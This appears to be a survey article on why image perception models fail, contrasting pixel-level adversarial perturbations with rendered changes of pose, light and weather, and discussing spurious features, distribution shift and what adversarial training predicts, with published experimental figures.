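# Semantic Scene Variation and Pixel-Level Perturbation as Sources of Perception Failure

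## Changing the pixels and changing the scene

A perception model is a neural network that turns an image into a description of what it shows, such as the label "car", a set of boxes around detected objects, or an estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. Self-driving cars, drones and driver-assistance systems use these outputs to steer and brake, so researchers search for inputs on which the models fail. One of their two main methods is to make small changes to the numbers that make up an image, usually too small for a person to notice. The other is to change the scene in front of the camera (the weather, the light, the position of a car, the layout of the road), which changes those numbers indirectly.

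A colour picture of one car on a road, if it is 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, is a list of 1.8 million numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. This list is the image x. If the car, the road and the camera stay the same, four numbers are enough to describe the scene: the distance to the car, its heading, the height of the sun and the density of the fog. These are the scene parameters, written θ. A renderer R is a program that computes the image x = R(θ) from these parameters, and the perception model F produces the answer F(x). The notation follows *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), where R can stand for a real camera as well as a simulator.

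### Two searches

An attacker who works on pixels wants the smallest perturbation δ, a list of 1.8 million small changes, that alters the model's answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

The bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. A common choice, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value; another, ℓ2, is the ordinary length of δ as a vector. The scene search has the same form, except that the change π comes before rendering:

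minimise ‖π‖ subject to F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ))

The result, θ + π, is a semantic counterexample. It might be the same car two metres farther away and turned ten degrees, which the model now labels a boat.

Every scene change is also a pixel change, δ = R(θ + π) − R(θ), but generally a very large one. Moving the car two metres alters thousands of pixel values by far more than a pixel-level attack allows. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) made this point about slightly rotated pictures: closeness in the norm is sufficient for two images to look alike, but not necessary. Conversely, a typical small δ matches no setting of distance, heading, sun and fog, because varying these four numbers reaches only a four-dimensional surface within a space of 1.8 million dimensions. The two searches therefore cover sets of images that barely overlap. The definitions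 don't settle whether a model fails in both sets for the same reason.

The size of π is hard to measure. Pixel values all share one scale, but metres, degrees and fog density do not, and Jain and colleagues doubted that any single function could capture distance in scene space. In their experiments, three people chose a separate step size for each scene parameter by looking at the rendered pictures. The "smallest scene change" therefore depends more on a human choice of units than the "smallest pixel change" does.

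Both formulas also compare the model's new answer with its old one, which makes sense only if the correct answer hasn't changed. The label "car" stays correct when the car moves, but the correct distance doesn't. If the car moves ten metres farther away, the estimate should rise by ten metres, and failure then means an error above some tolerance. A semantic variation is therefore a change in scene parameters that either leaves the correct answer as it was or changes it in a known way. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, treats rotation, shifting and padding as harmless to the content. It makes a partial exception for questions about where things are, since a rotation can change what counts as "left of" and so change the correct answer.

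### Following the gradient

Finding the smallest δ exactly is too hard for a large network, so attackers approximate. A loss function gives a single number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. In training, a computer works out how the loss responds to each weight in the network and moves every weight so as to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how the loss responds to each pixel value, and moves the pixels so as to push the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

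δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. One such change has almost no effect, but a million of them can change the model's answer because they all raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves any value outside the allowed bound back to its edge.

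Jain and colleagues carried both methods over to scenes by treating the renderer and the network as one long function and applying the chain rule:

gradient for θ = (∂R/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇ₓ loss

For fog, the formula multiplies how much each pixel value changes when the fog thickens slightly by how much the loss rises per unit change in that value. Adding up these products over all 1.8 million values gives the rise in loss per unit of fog. The attacker thickens the fog if the sum is positive and thins it if the sum is negative. The projection step of PGD now keeps the scene possible, for instance by keeping the car on the road.

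The calculation needs a differentiable renderer, which computes how each pixel changes with each scene parameter. With such a renderer, it takes little computation. Beresna and Fiume (2026), in *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport*, obtained gradients for all the parameters of a scene in a single backward pass, for any score computable from the image. They also found that scene parameters that dominated one score, such as a glare index, could have a negligible effect on another. If the same holds when the score is a network's loss, a list of "dangerous" scene parameters applies only to the model and task for which it was computed.

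Discontinuities and limited tools make the scene version less dependable than the pixel version. The edge of a car or shadow jumps from one pixel to the next as the scene changes, and *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) notes that differentiating across such discontinuities takes special care. According to *UNDREAM* (2025), differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D lack complex weather and simulation features, while the realistic platforms that attackers prefer, such as the driving simulator CARLA, supply no gradients. *UNDREAM* presents a framework meant to close this gap.

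The remaining obstacle is the shape of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues searched over only three numbers, a rotation angle and two shifts, and found that the loss had many local maxima where a gradient search gets stuck. For a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, two hundred gradient steps found hardly more failures than a single random draw. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gradient search found more than three times as many failures as a random draw, but still missed most of those found by an exhaustive search. So when a gradient search over scenes finds no failures, that is weak evidence that the model is safe. With only three numbers, Engstrom and colleagues could instead test a grid of 775 combinations for each image, which would be impossible for pixels. A grid becomes impractical as the number of scene parameters grows. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller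 and Ghanem (2020) had eight parameters and no gradients, so they rendered 20,000 random scenes for each class of object, kept the 100 on which the detector did worst, and trained a generative network to propose more scenes like them.

### The case for searching scenes

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argue for shifting effort from pixels to scenes, because a wrong label does harm only if it leads to a collision or a needless stop, and many wrong labels lead to neither. They recommend that testers search among changes that could arise in use, such as a car in an unusual position, and judge each failure by a requirement on the whole system, such as always keeping the vehicle at least two metres from any obstacle. They also recommend that developers then retrain the network on the failures that break the requirement, and let the rest of the system use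 the network's confidence as well as its label.

Their example came from a study of automatic emergency braking, in which the network misclassified two simulated images of a car. The car was too far away to matter in the first image, but in the second it was close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, where a missed detection could bring the vehicles too near each other. Both errors count equally in a tally of wrong labels. Retraining was the proposed remedy, but in a first trial it only lowered the speed of the collisions and did not prevent them.

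Dreossi and colleagues thought pixel-level attacks were worth considering "with a security mind set", but their claim was about priorities. Seshia, Jha and Dreossi went further in a later journal article with the same title. They argued that pixel-level robustness is unnecessary where the perturbed inputs cause no failure of the system, and that makers of small devices with little computing power can put their effort elsewhere. That seems right as a conditional claim, but someone still has to show, for each system, that no perturbation within the bound leads to a crash. This condition looks hardest to meet where an attacker can reach the camera feed.

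The recommendations can also be followed separately. Jain and colleagues searched scene parameters but counted wrong labels and missed detections, with no vehicle in the loop. A pixel-level attack could likewise be judged by whether the car crashes. Comparing pixel failures from a labelling test with scene failures from a driving simulator changes both the kind of input and the standard of failure, so either could explain a difference in the results.

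### What authors mean by "semantic"

The word "semantic" covers at least four practices. In the strictest one, the experimenter changes scene parameters and renders the scene again. Jain and colleagues varied the position, orientation, colour and shape of cars, the weather and the foliage. Hamdi and colleagues varied camera position, light direction, weather and the layout of a drone race course. The scene parameters describe each failure in terms an engineer can act on.

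Rotating or shifting a finished picture needs no renderer. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the picture's size. They called these changes "spatial", but later papers on semantic attacks treat them as related. These changes are a poor substitute for turning the car, because rotating a photograph also tilts the horizon and never shows the car's other side.

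In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) used "semantic" for any altered image that a person would still label the same way, however many pixels have changed. Their method shifts the hue and saturation of a whole picture but keeps its brightness, so a horse may turn green. Their definition allows this because it doesn't require that the scene could exist.

Other authors use a second neural network to edit images. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, recoloured photographs with a colourisation network and, in a separate attack, blended in textures from other photographs. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) generates images with a text-guided diffusion model and has a version for three-dimensional objects. These images can look more natural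 than a picture of a green horse. But one edit may change several properties at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the failure.

Work outside this literature can use "semantic" in the opposite way. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025), on detecting manipulated images, reserves "semantic" for content that a generative model adds to a picture, and calls colour changes "photometric" and rotations "geometric". Readers therefore need to know which changes the experimenters made to interpret a result about "semantic robustness".

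### Spurious features and distribution shift

Why would a model fail when the sun drops or the car turns? Two explanations recur, and authors often run them together.

A spurious feature is a property that occurs with the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes this as association without causation. When Bhattad and colleagues' method recoloured a road from grey to blue, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "tench", a freshwater fish, although the car was still visible. Blue water is common in pictures of tench, so the network had probably learned to associate blue surroundings with the fish. This is a single example, and it was selected by an attack.

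Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of inputs in training and in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) separates changes in how often each label occurs from changes in what the inputs for a given label look like. A survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), defines covariate shift, the type that best fits weather, as a change in the inputs while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. For example, fog changes how a car looks in an image but not its correct label.

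A spurious feature can cause errors without any shift. Researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train models to recognise blond hair. It contains very few blond men, so models typically learn to use "man" as evidence of "not blond", as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains. They fail on blond men from the same collection. These errors barely lower average accuracy because the group is small, a pattern that *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes across many benchmarks. *Spawrious* (2023) lists CelebA, along with a set of bird images with matching and mismatching backgrounds, among the tests that have spurious correlations but no unseen domain.

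A shift can also occur without a spurious feature. If the training pictures contained no fog, fog could not have correlated with any label, so a model that misses cars in fog fails only because the input is unfamiliar. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) makes the same distinction between benchmarks: in standard tests of generalisation to a new domain, the features specific to each domain do not correlate with the classes. Real datasets can be harder to classify. According to *Spawrious*, the later test pictures in FMoW, a set of satellite images, pose a new domain without reversing any spurious correlation, but *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* counts FMoW as an example of both domain shift and spurious correlation.

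*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* attributes spurious correlation generally to a selection bias between groups, which makes it a kind of distribution shift. It is still worth separating from other shifts because the remedies differ. Foggy pictures help a model that was trained without them. A model that relies on blue to identify fish needs pictures of fish without blue water and of blue scenes without fish.

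Identifying the cause of a semantic counterexample requires knowledge of the training data, which people running a scene search often lack. Suppose a model misses a car when the sun is low. If the training set had no scenes with low sun, the likely cause is distribution shift. If low sun appeared mostly with empty roads, the model likely relied on a spurious feature, treating low sun as a sign that no car was present. If low sun was common and evenly spread over roads with and without cars, neither explanation works.

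### Why failure rates are hard to compare

Published failure rates answer different questions. Some report how often a model fails on changes drawn from a distribution, which is average-case counting. Others count an image as a failure if any change in an allowed set defeats the model, which is worst-case counting. Engstrom and colleagues did both with one network, a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photographs, and one set of rotations and shifts:

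| Rotation and shift applied to each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.96% |
| One at random | 63.39% |
| The worst of 10 random ones | 47.83% |
| The worst of 775 on a grid | 31.42% |

The network is the same in every row. Rotation and shift lower its accuracy by about 13 percentage points by one measure and about 45 by another. Hosseini and Poovendran found an even wider gap with colour. One random shift in hue caused errors on a little over 14% of images, while up to 1,000 tries per image, with growing shifts in saturation, lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%.

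The size of the set matters as much as the method of counting. Jain and colleagues drew five rotations for each object and kept one that fooled the network, if any did. Accuracy was 83.0% when the rotations stayed within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and 58.2% when they could reach 0.75 radians (about 43 degrees). They call this baseline "random", but selecting from five rotations this way brings the result closer to the worst case than a single random draw would.

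Some failure rates are percentages of scenes rather than images. Hamdi and colleagues reported that a detector failed on 45.7% of random scenes and on 80.5% of the scenes that their trained adversary proposed. The lower figure estimates how common failure is across the range of scenes they allowed. The higher one measures how well the adversary finds scenes that cause failure, and an adversary that proposed the same bad scene every time would score 100%. Hamdi and colleagues checked for that and found variety in the proposals, but the 80.5% figure still does not measure how often a driver would meet such a scene.

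*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise between average and worst case called probabilistic robustness, which requires the model to be right on most perturbations but not all. This suits scenes well, since a road user cares how much of the weather is dangerous. However, it requires a distribution over scenes, and simulations usually sample uniformly between a minimum and a maximum, which is not how fog or low sun occurs on real roads. Pixel-level work mostly reports the worst case within a tiny set, while scene work often reports an average over a large one, so we learn very little about which danger is greater by comparing the two percentages.

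### Three claims to test

The case for scene search contains three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. **Scene search finds different failures.** That the images differ follows from the definitions. The claim has substance only if the weaknesses differ too, and it would lose most of its force if the models that resist pixel-level perturbation turned out to be the ones that cope with changed scenes.
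2. **These failures come from spurious features or distribution shift.** Failures in scenes that the training data covered well, with no misleading property attached to them, would count against it.
3. **Pixel-level robustness does not remove them.** The relevant models are those with adversarial training, that is, training on the worst perturbation found within a set bound. Hosseini and Poovendran tried their colour shifts on one such network and accuracy fell to 8.4%, hardly better than the 5.7% of the ordinary network. This was a single model on small pictures, under a change that no sun or fog produces. A fair test needs models of similar ordinary accuracy and changes that could happen in front of a camera.

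## What theory predicts about the two kinds of failure

Adversarial training protects a model, at best, on the set of images it trained against. Whether the protection should also extend to a turned car or a foggy road depends on how far such images lie outside that set and on which features the model learned to use to resist the attack.

### How far a pixel bound reaches

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a usual input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, each scaled here from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). A common ℓ∞ bound is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses this bound for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A common ℓ2 bound for ImageNet is 3. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton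 and Lewis, 2025), for example, studies networks trained at bounds of 1, 3 and 5.

Suppose a black area meets a white one along an edge running the full height of the image, and the edge moves sideways by one pixel. Most people wouldn't notice the difference, but a column of 224 pixels flips from black to white, so 672 values (three per pixel) change by 1.0. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1.0, about 32 times the ℓ∞ bound, and an ℓ2 size of √672, or about 26, nearly nine times the ℓ2 bound.

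Brightening every value by 8/255 only just satisfies the ℓ∞ bound, but the change has an ℓ2 size of √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12, four times the ℓ2 bound.

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Common bound, for comparison | 0.03 | 3 |
| Full-height black-white edge moves one pixel | 1.0 | 26 |
| Full-height edge between two greys 8/255 apart moves one pixel | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| Black-white edge only three pixels high moves one pixel | 1.0 | 3 |
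| Every value rises by 8/255 | 0.03 | 12 |

Bounds of this size therefore cover slight changes in exposure or tint, faint sensor noise, very thin haze, and the movement of objects that barely stand out from their background. A white haze that makes up 3% of every pixel changes a black pixel by 0.03. The bounds cannot cover a car that turns, a camera that shifts, a hard shadow that moves across the road, or fog thick enough to trouble a driver. Raising the bound wouldn't help, because a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge can require an ℓ∞ bound of 1.0, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

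An image outside the bound does not necessarily fool the model, though. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews the geometry of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where a network's answer changes. In most random directions this surface is far from a typical image, so random noise fools the network only when its variance is very large. In a few directions the surface is very close, and attacks find those directions. Whether a scene change fools a network therefore depends on the change's direction as well as its size, and the directions to which a network is sensitive depend on the features it has learned.

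### Faint patterns that predict the label

One influential theory holds that pixel-level attacks work by altering features that really do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

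- **Useful features:** the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, so the feature tends to agree with the label.
- **Robustly useful features:** the average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ), taken over all allowed perturbations δ, is at least some γ > 0. The feature still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has done the worst.
- **Useful, non-robust features:** the feature is useful, but the attacker can push that second average below zero.

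Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain non-robust features that suffice for classification. They built a training set in which only such features matched the labels. They perturbed each picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as another class they had chosen, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". The whole set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

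| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most informative because every dog in that version received the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shape of a dog would misclassify real dogs, and its accuracy would fall towards zero. The 43.7% accuracy on ten classes must therefore come from the perturbations, which evidently contain patterns, invisible to people, that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

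Some replies to the experiment narrow what it establishes. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using ten features with proven robustness, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, where guessing gives 10%. With the fixed-label set, it reached only 6.8%. Leakage therefore explains part of the random-label result but apparently none of the fixed-label one.

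Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that contain no useful features. His method pushes the target network towards the wrong label while pushing ten other networks towards the right one. With an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, these attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent attacks fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his attacks, the new network scored 2.5% on real photographs, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks.

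He also made a data set without any non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can resist very large perturbations on this data. But when he trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. So a learned boundary can differ from the true one even when the data contain no non-robust features.

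In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Ilyas, Engstrom and their co-authors accepted that such "bugs" exist. Neither reply refutes their original claim, which was only that useful non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. Fixing the bugs will therefore not remove the vulnerability.

It is more doubtful whether these patterns deserve to be called features of the world. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used several methods to train networks on images prepared to contain only non-robust features. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy from training on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this ratio was 0.645 for ordinary training with labels and 0.074 for contrastive learning, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. Images with only robust features gave 0.880 and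 0.775, respectively. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

Gorton and Lewis propose superposition as a rival mechanism. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. An attacker can then activate many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the targeted feature. On this view, the mislabelled images teach a new network something because they contain jumbled pieces of useful circuits. In a toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it directly, so they could not test whether it makes those networks vulnerable. If superposition is the main cause, pixel-level attacks reveal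 more about how the network stores features than about what its training data contain.

The experiment still indicates that pixel-level attacks expose predictive features that people do not use, as well as meaningless noise. Scene search is therefore not the only way to find reliance on the wrong features. But "non-robust" and "spurious" are different properties. Blue water around a fish is spurious, but it covers thousands of pixels, so no change of 8/255 removes it. A faint pattern left by one camera's sensor could be both spurious and non-robust. A fine texture that belongs to an animal's fur could be non-robust without being spurious.

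### A two-feature example

Adversarial training favours features that only a large pixel change can alter. Its objective does not measure whether a feature will still match the label in a new setting. An example with two numbers instead of an image shows what can happen as a result.

The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature equals 0.1 × y, so its sign always matches the label. The spurious feature is ±1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2.

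| Classifier | Training distribution | Under attack | Correlation falls to chance, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the core feature | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of the spurious feature | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The attacker can turn a core value of +0.1 into −0.1, which makes the core classifier wrong every time. A spurious value of +1 falls no lower than 0.8, so it keeps its sign. No classifier can do better than 90% under attack, because the attacker can set the core feature to zero in every example, leaving only the spurious one. The best robust classifier therefore uses the spurious feature. If that feature comes to match the label only half the time, this classifier does no better than guessing, while the core classifier still makes no mistakes without an attack.

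On a road, the core feature might be a distant pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk, who differs from the background by a few brightness levels, and the spurious feature might be a bright zebra crossing. This example rests on several assumptions.

The conflict arises only if the attacker's bound lies between the sizes of the two features. With a bound of 0.05, the core classifier also scores 100% under attack, and the conflict disappears. The shift must also leave the core feature intact. Thick fog, for example, would degrade the core feature of a distant pedestrian. Finally, ordinary training must find the core feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer network that quickly learns the spurious feature and barely learns the core one under ordinary gradient descent. Its accuracy equals the share of cases in which the spurious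 feature matches the label. Such a network would fall to 50% after the shift with or without adversarial training.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved a more general version for linear regression. If a model predicts by multiplying features by weights θ, the worst perturbation within a bound ε raises the size of every error by exactly ε‖θ‖q. Adversarial training therefore minimises

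average of (|error| + ε‖θ‖q)²

The norm in the penalty depends on the attack. It is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an ℓ2 attack, and the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack.

If a core and a spurious feature carry nearly the same signal at the same scale, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. Splitting the weight lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.71 for an ℓ2 attack and from 1 to 0.5 for an ℓ1 attack, which favors using the spurious feature. For an ℓ∞ attack the penalty stays at 1, so splitting has no benefit. But if the spurious feature is ten times larger, as in the two-number example, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect on the output as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so using it lowers the penalty for an ℓ∞ attack too.

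Moayeri and colleagues checked this in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features grew with the attacker's bound for ℓ1 and ℓ2, but for ℓ∞ it grew only after they scaled those features up. When they disturbed the correlations, models that could use every feature consistently degraded more than models restricted to the core ones. They also measured the same effect in image classifiers, which is covered with the training experiments.

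### When pixel-level robustness helps

Reversing the sizes can reverse the result. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a model from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues with one large feature and many small ones. Suppose the large feature is ±1 and matches the label 95% of the time, while each of 10,000 small features averages 0.03 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. A single small feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sum of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label makes the sum wrong 99.9% of the time but barely changes the large feature.

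Adversarial training therefore produces a classifier that ignores the small features and relies on the large one, which gives 95% accuracy. Suppose the small features come from one camera's sensor, and the manufacturer switches to a different camera. A classifier that sums the small features drops to 50% accuracy, while the large feature still gives 95%. Pixel-level robustness protects against the distribution shift in this case, because the shift breaks the same features that a small perturbation can alter.

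Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study the range between these two cases in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Their model has one core feature and one spurious feature, each with random variation. They vary how often the spurious feature matches the label and how "separable" each feature is, meaning how far apart its two groups of values lie relative to their spread. They train a linear classifier, perturb the data against it, train a second classifier on the perturbed data, and compare the two on test data where the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the label.

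Adversarial training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy on the balanced test data when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable than the core one. Small ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy across a broad range of separability when the correlation was moderate, and also when it was strong but the core feature was more separable. The few gains with ℓ2 perturbations looked like noise. Adversarial training therefore does not always increase reliance on spurious features, but this evidence comes from linear classifiers on synthetic data with a very small perturbation bound (0.01).

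All of these cases involve a change in how features relate to labels. Tramèr and Boneh also have a less encouraging theorem about changes in position, such as a car shifting within the picture. They arrange the features of the same model in a grid, like pixels, with the large feature at one position. A small rotation or shift can move that feature to any of N positions; shifts of up to three pixels each way give N = 49.

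A classifier that looks for the large feature resists ℓ∞ noise but fails when a shift hides that feature among the others. A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring those N positions and adding up the remaining small features, but it then fails under noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for any classifier, the average of the two worst-case error rates is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. For large N, no classifier can do much better on this average than one that always gives the same answer.

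This conflict involves no spurious feature and no distribution shift in the usual sense. It therefore supports the claim that pixel-level robustness leaves some scene failures in place, but not the usual explanation of those failures. The conflict depends on a robust feature that occupies a single position, whereas a real car covers many pixels and a network can learn to recognise it wherever it appears. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data.

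### Reasons to expect transfer

The best theoretical argument for transfer concerns random noise. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input value moves the image across the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 away, although the noise has a typical ℓ2 size of 39 in a 224 × 224 image. Moving the boundary farther from the image lowers the error rate in noise, and errors in noise imply that a small adversarial perturbation exists.

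In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) treat adversarial errors and errors in random noise as one phenomenon. They expect robustness to both to improve together, along with robustness to more realistic image corruptions. The argument is convincing for noise, which spreads over all directions at once. Turning a car, however, moves the image in one highly structured direction, and we can infer little about errors far along that direction from the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

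If an attacker perturbs every image in a collection, the adversarial loss on the original images equals the ordinary loss on the perturbed ones. Adversarial training is thus a kind of training for distribution shift. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) builds on this equality and extends its guarantee to general shifts, as long as the test distribution stays within a set Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. That distance is, roughly, the smallest average change to the images that turns one collection into the other.

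Such a guarantee covers more than a bound on single images does. If the training set already contains cars at every position, moving all of them by one pixel changes each image a great deal but leaves the collection almost the same. Ordinary training should handle that shift too, though. If fog never appeared in training, every foggy image is far from every clear one, so the new collection lies outside any distance small enough to be useful.

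*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, published in August 2026, compares training for the worst distribution within a set distance with a rival method. It finds a tighter bound for worst-case training when the real shift runs in the worst-case direction, even if the developer has set the distance somewhat too small. Changes in weather and traffic are not chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses, so developers cannot assume that real shifts run in that direction.

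Simple models can also mislead in either direction. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on a simple Gaussian problem after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, even when the attack effectively mislabels almost all the data. This does not happen with CIFAR-10 photographs. Wang and colleagues' result on transfer depends on the separability of each feature, which they could set in synthetic data but found hard to measure in real images. Without that measurement, nobody can calculate in advance whether adversarial training will make a particular car detector more or less dependent on the road around the car.

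## Experiments that vary pose, light and background in rendered or edited images

Researchers can't predict from theory which scene changes will make a particular network fail, so they render the changes and count the errors. Later studies of pose start from the experiment in *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018).

### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional object models and kept the 30 best, of which 20 were vehicles, such as a school bus and a taxi, and 10 were other street objects, such as a traffic light. All belong to ImageNet classes. They mainly tested Google's Inception-v3, which labels 77.45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. It labelled 83.23% of the rendered objects correctly in 36 ordinary views, so rendering alone did little to reduce accuracy.

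They then varied six scene parameters: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards), roll (tipping sideways), and the object's horizontal position, vertical position and depth. They sampled each parameter uniformly at random from its whole range and used a plain background, so the network had only the object to classify by. For the median object, the network gave the right label in 3.09% of poses. It made confident errors across the whole range, while its correct answers clustered around a few angles and at close distances. Across all 30 objects, the network used 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

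A second test changed one parameter at a time. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses that the network classified correctly, tried 100 random new values of each parameter, and noted the smallest change that caused an error. The median was 10.31 degrees for yaw, 8.02 for pitch and 9.17 for roll. A sideways shift of two pixels could also cause an error. However, the starting poses came from the random search, so many may already have been near the limit of what the network could recognise. The network would probably still recognise an upright bus after larger changes.

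They also compared three ways of finding a pose that produces a chosen wrong label. All three started from the best of 300 random poses.

| Search method | Median share of attempts that produced the chosen label |
|---|---|
| More random poses | 78% |
| Gradient estimated by finite differences | 92% |
| Gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% |

The finite-difference method changes each parameter slightly, renders the scene again and measures how the loss changes. Alcorn and colleagues stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, which gave nine parameters in total, so each step needed 18 pictures. A pixel-level attack using the same method would need hundreds of thousands of pictures per step. The differentiable renderer produced cruder pictures and noisy gradients. Its result is not strictly comparable with the other two, but it suggests that a gradient for the scene is not necessarily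 useful.

The failures carried over to other networks, although the best-known figures are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Alcorn and colleagues selected poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. On the median object, two other ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, mislabelled 99.9% and 99.4% of these poses. But AlexNet also mislabels 99.67% of random poses, so selecting poses that fool Inception-v3 hardly raised AlexNet's error rate. Agreement between the wrong labels is stronger evidence. Out of 1,000 possible labels, ResNet-50 chose the same wrong one as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, and AlexNet did so in 10.1%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it had been trained to detect.

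Light seemed to have little effect, as accuracy on the median object differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark settings. But accuracy started near 3% and could barely fall further, so this test could not have revealed a large effect of light on objects in ordinary poses. The directional light also always pointed straight down, so the test did not cover low sun or long shadows.

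### Poses that people find hard

Random sampling produces many views that are rare in real life, such as a bus upside down in mid-air. When all three angles are spread evenly over a full circle, only about 6% of poses leave an object within 30 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll, even counting the double flips that bring it upright again. A network that recognised all of those poses and no others would score about 6%. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the figure of 3.09% about how often a network misses a bus standing on its wheels. Alcorn and colleagues themselves considered classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

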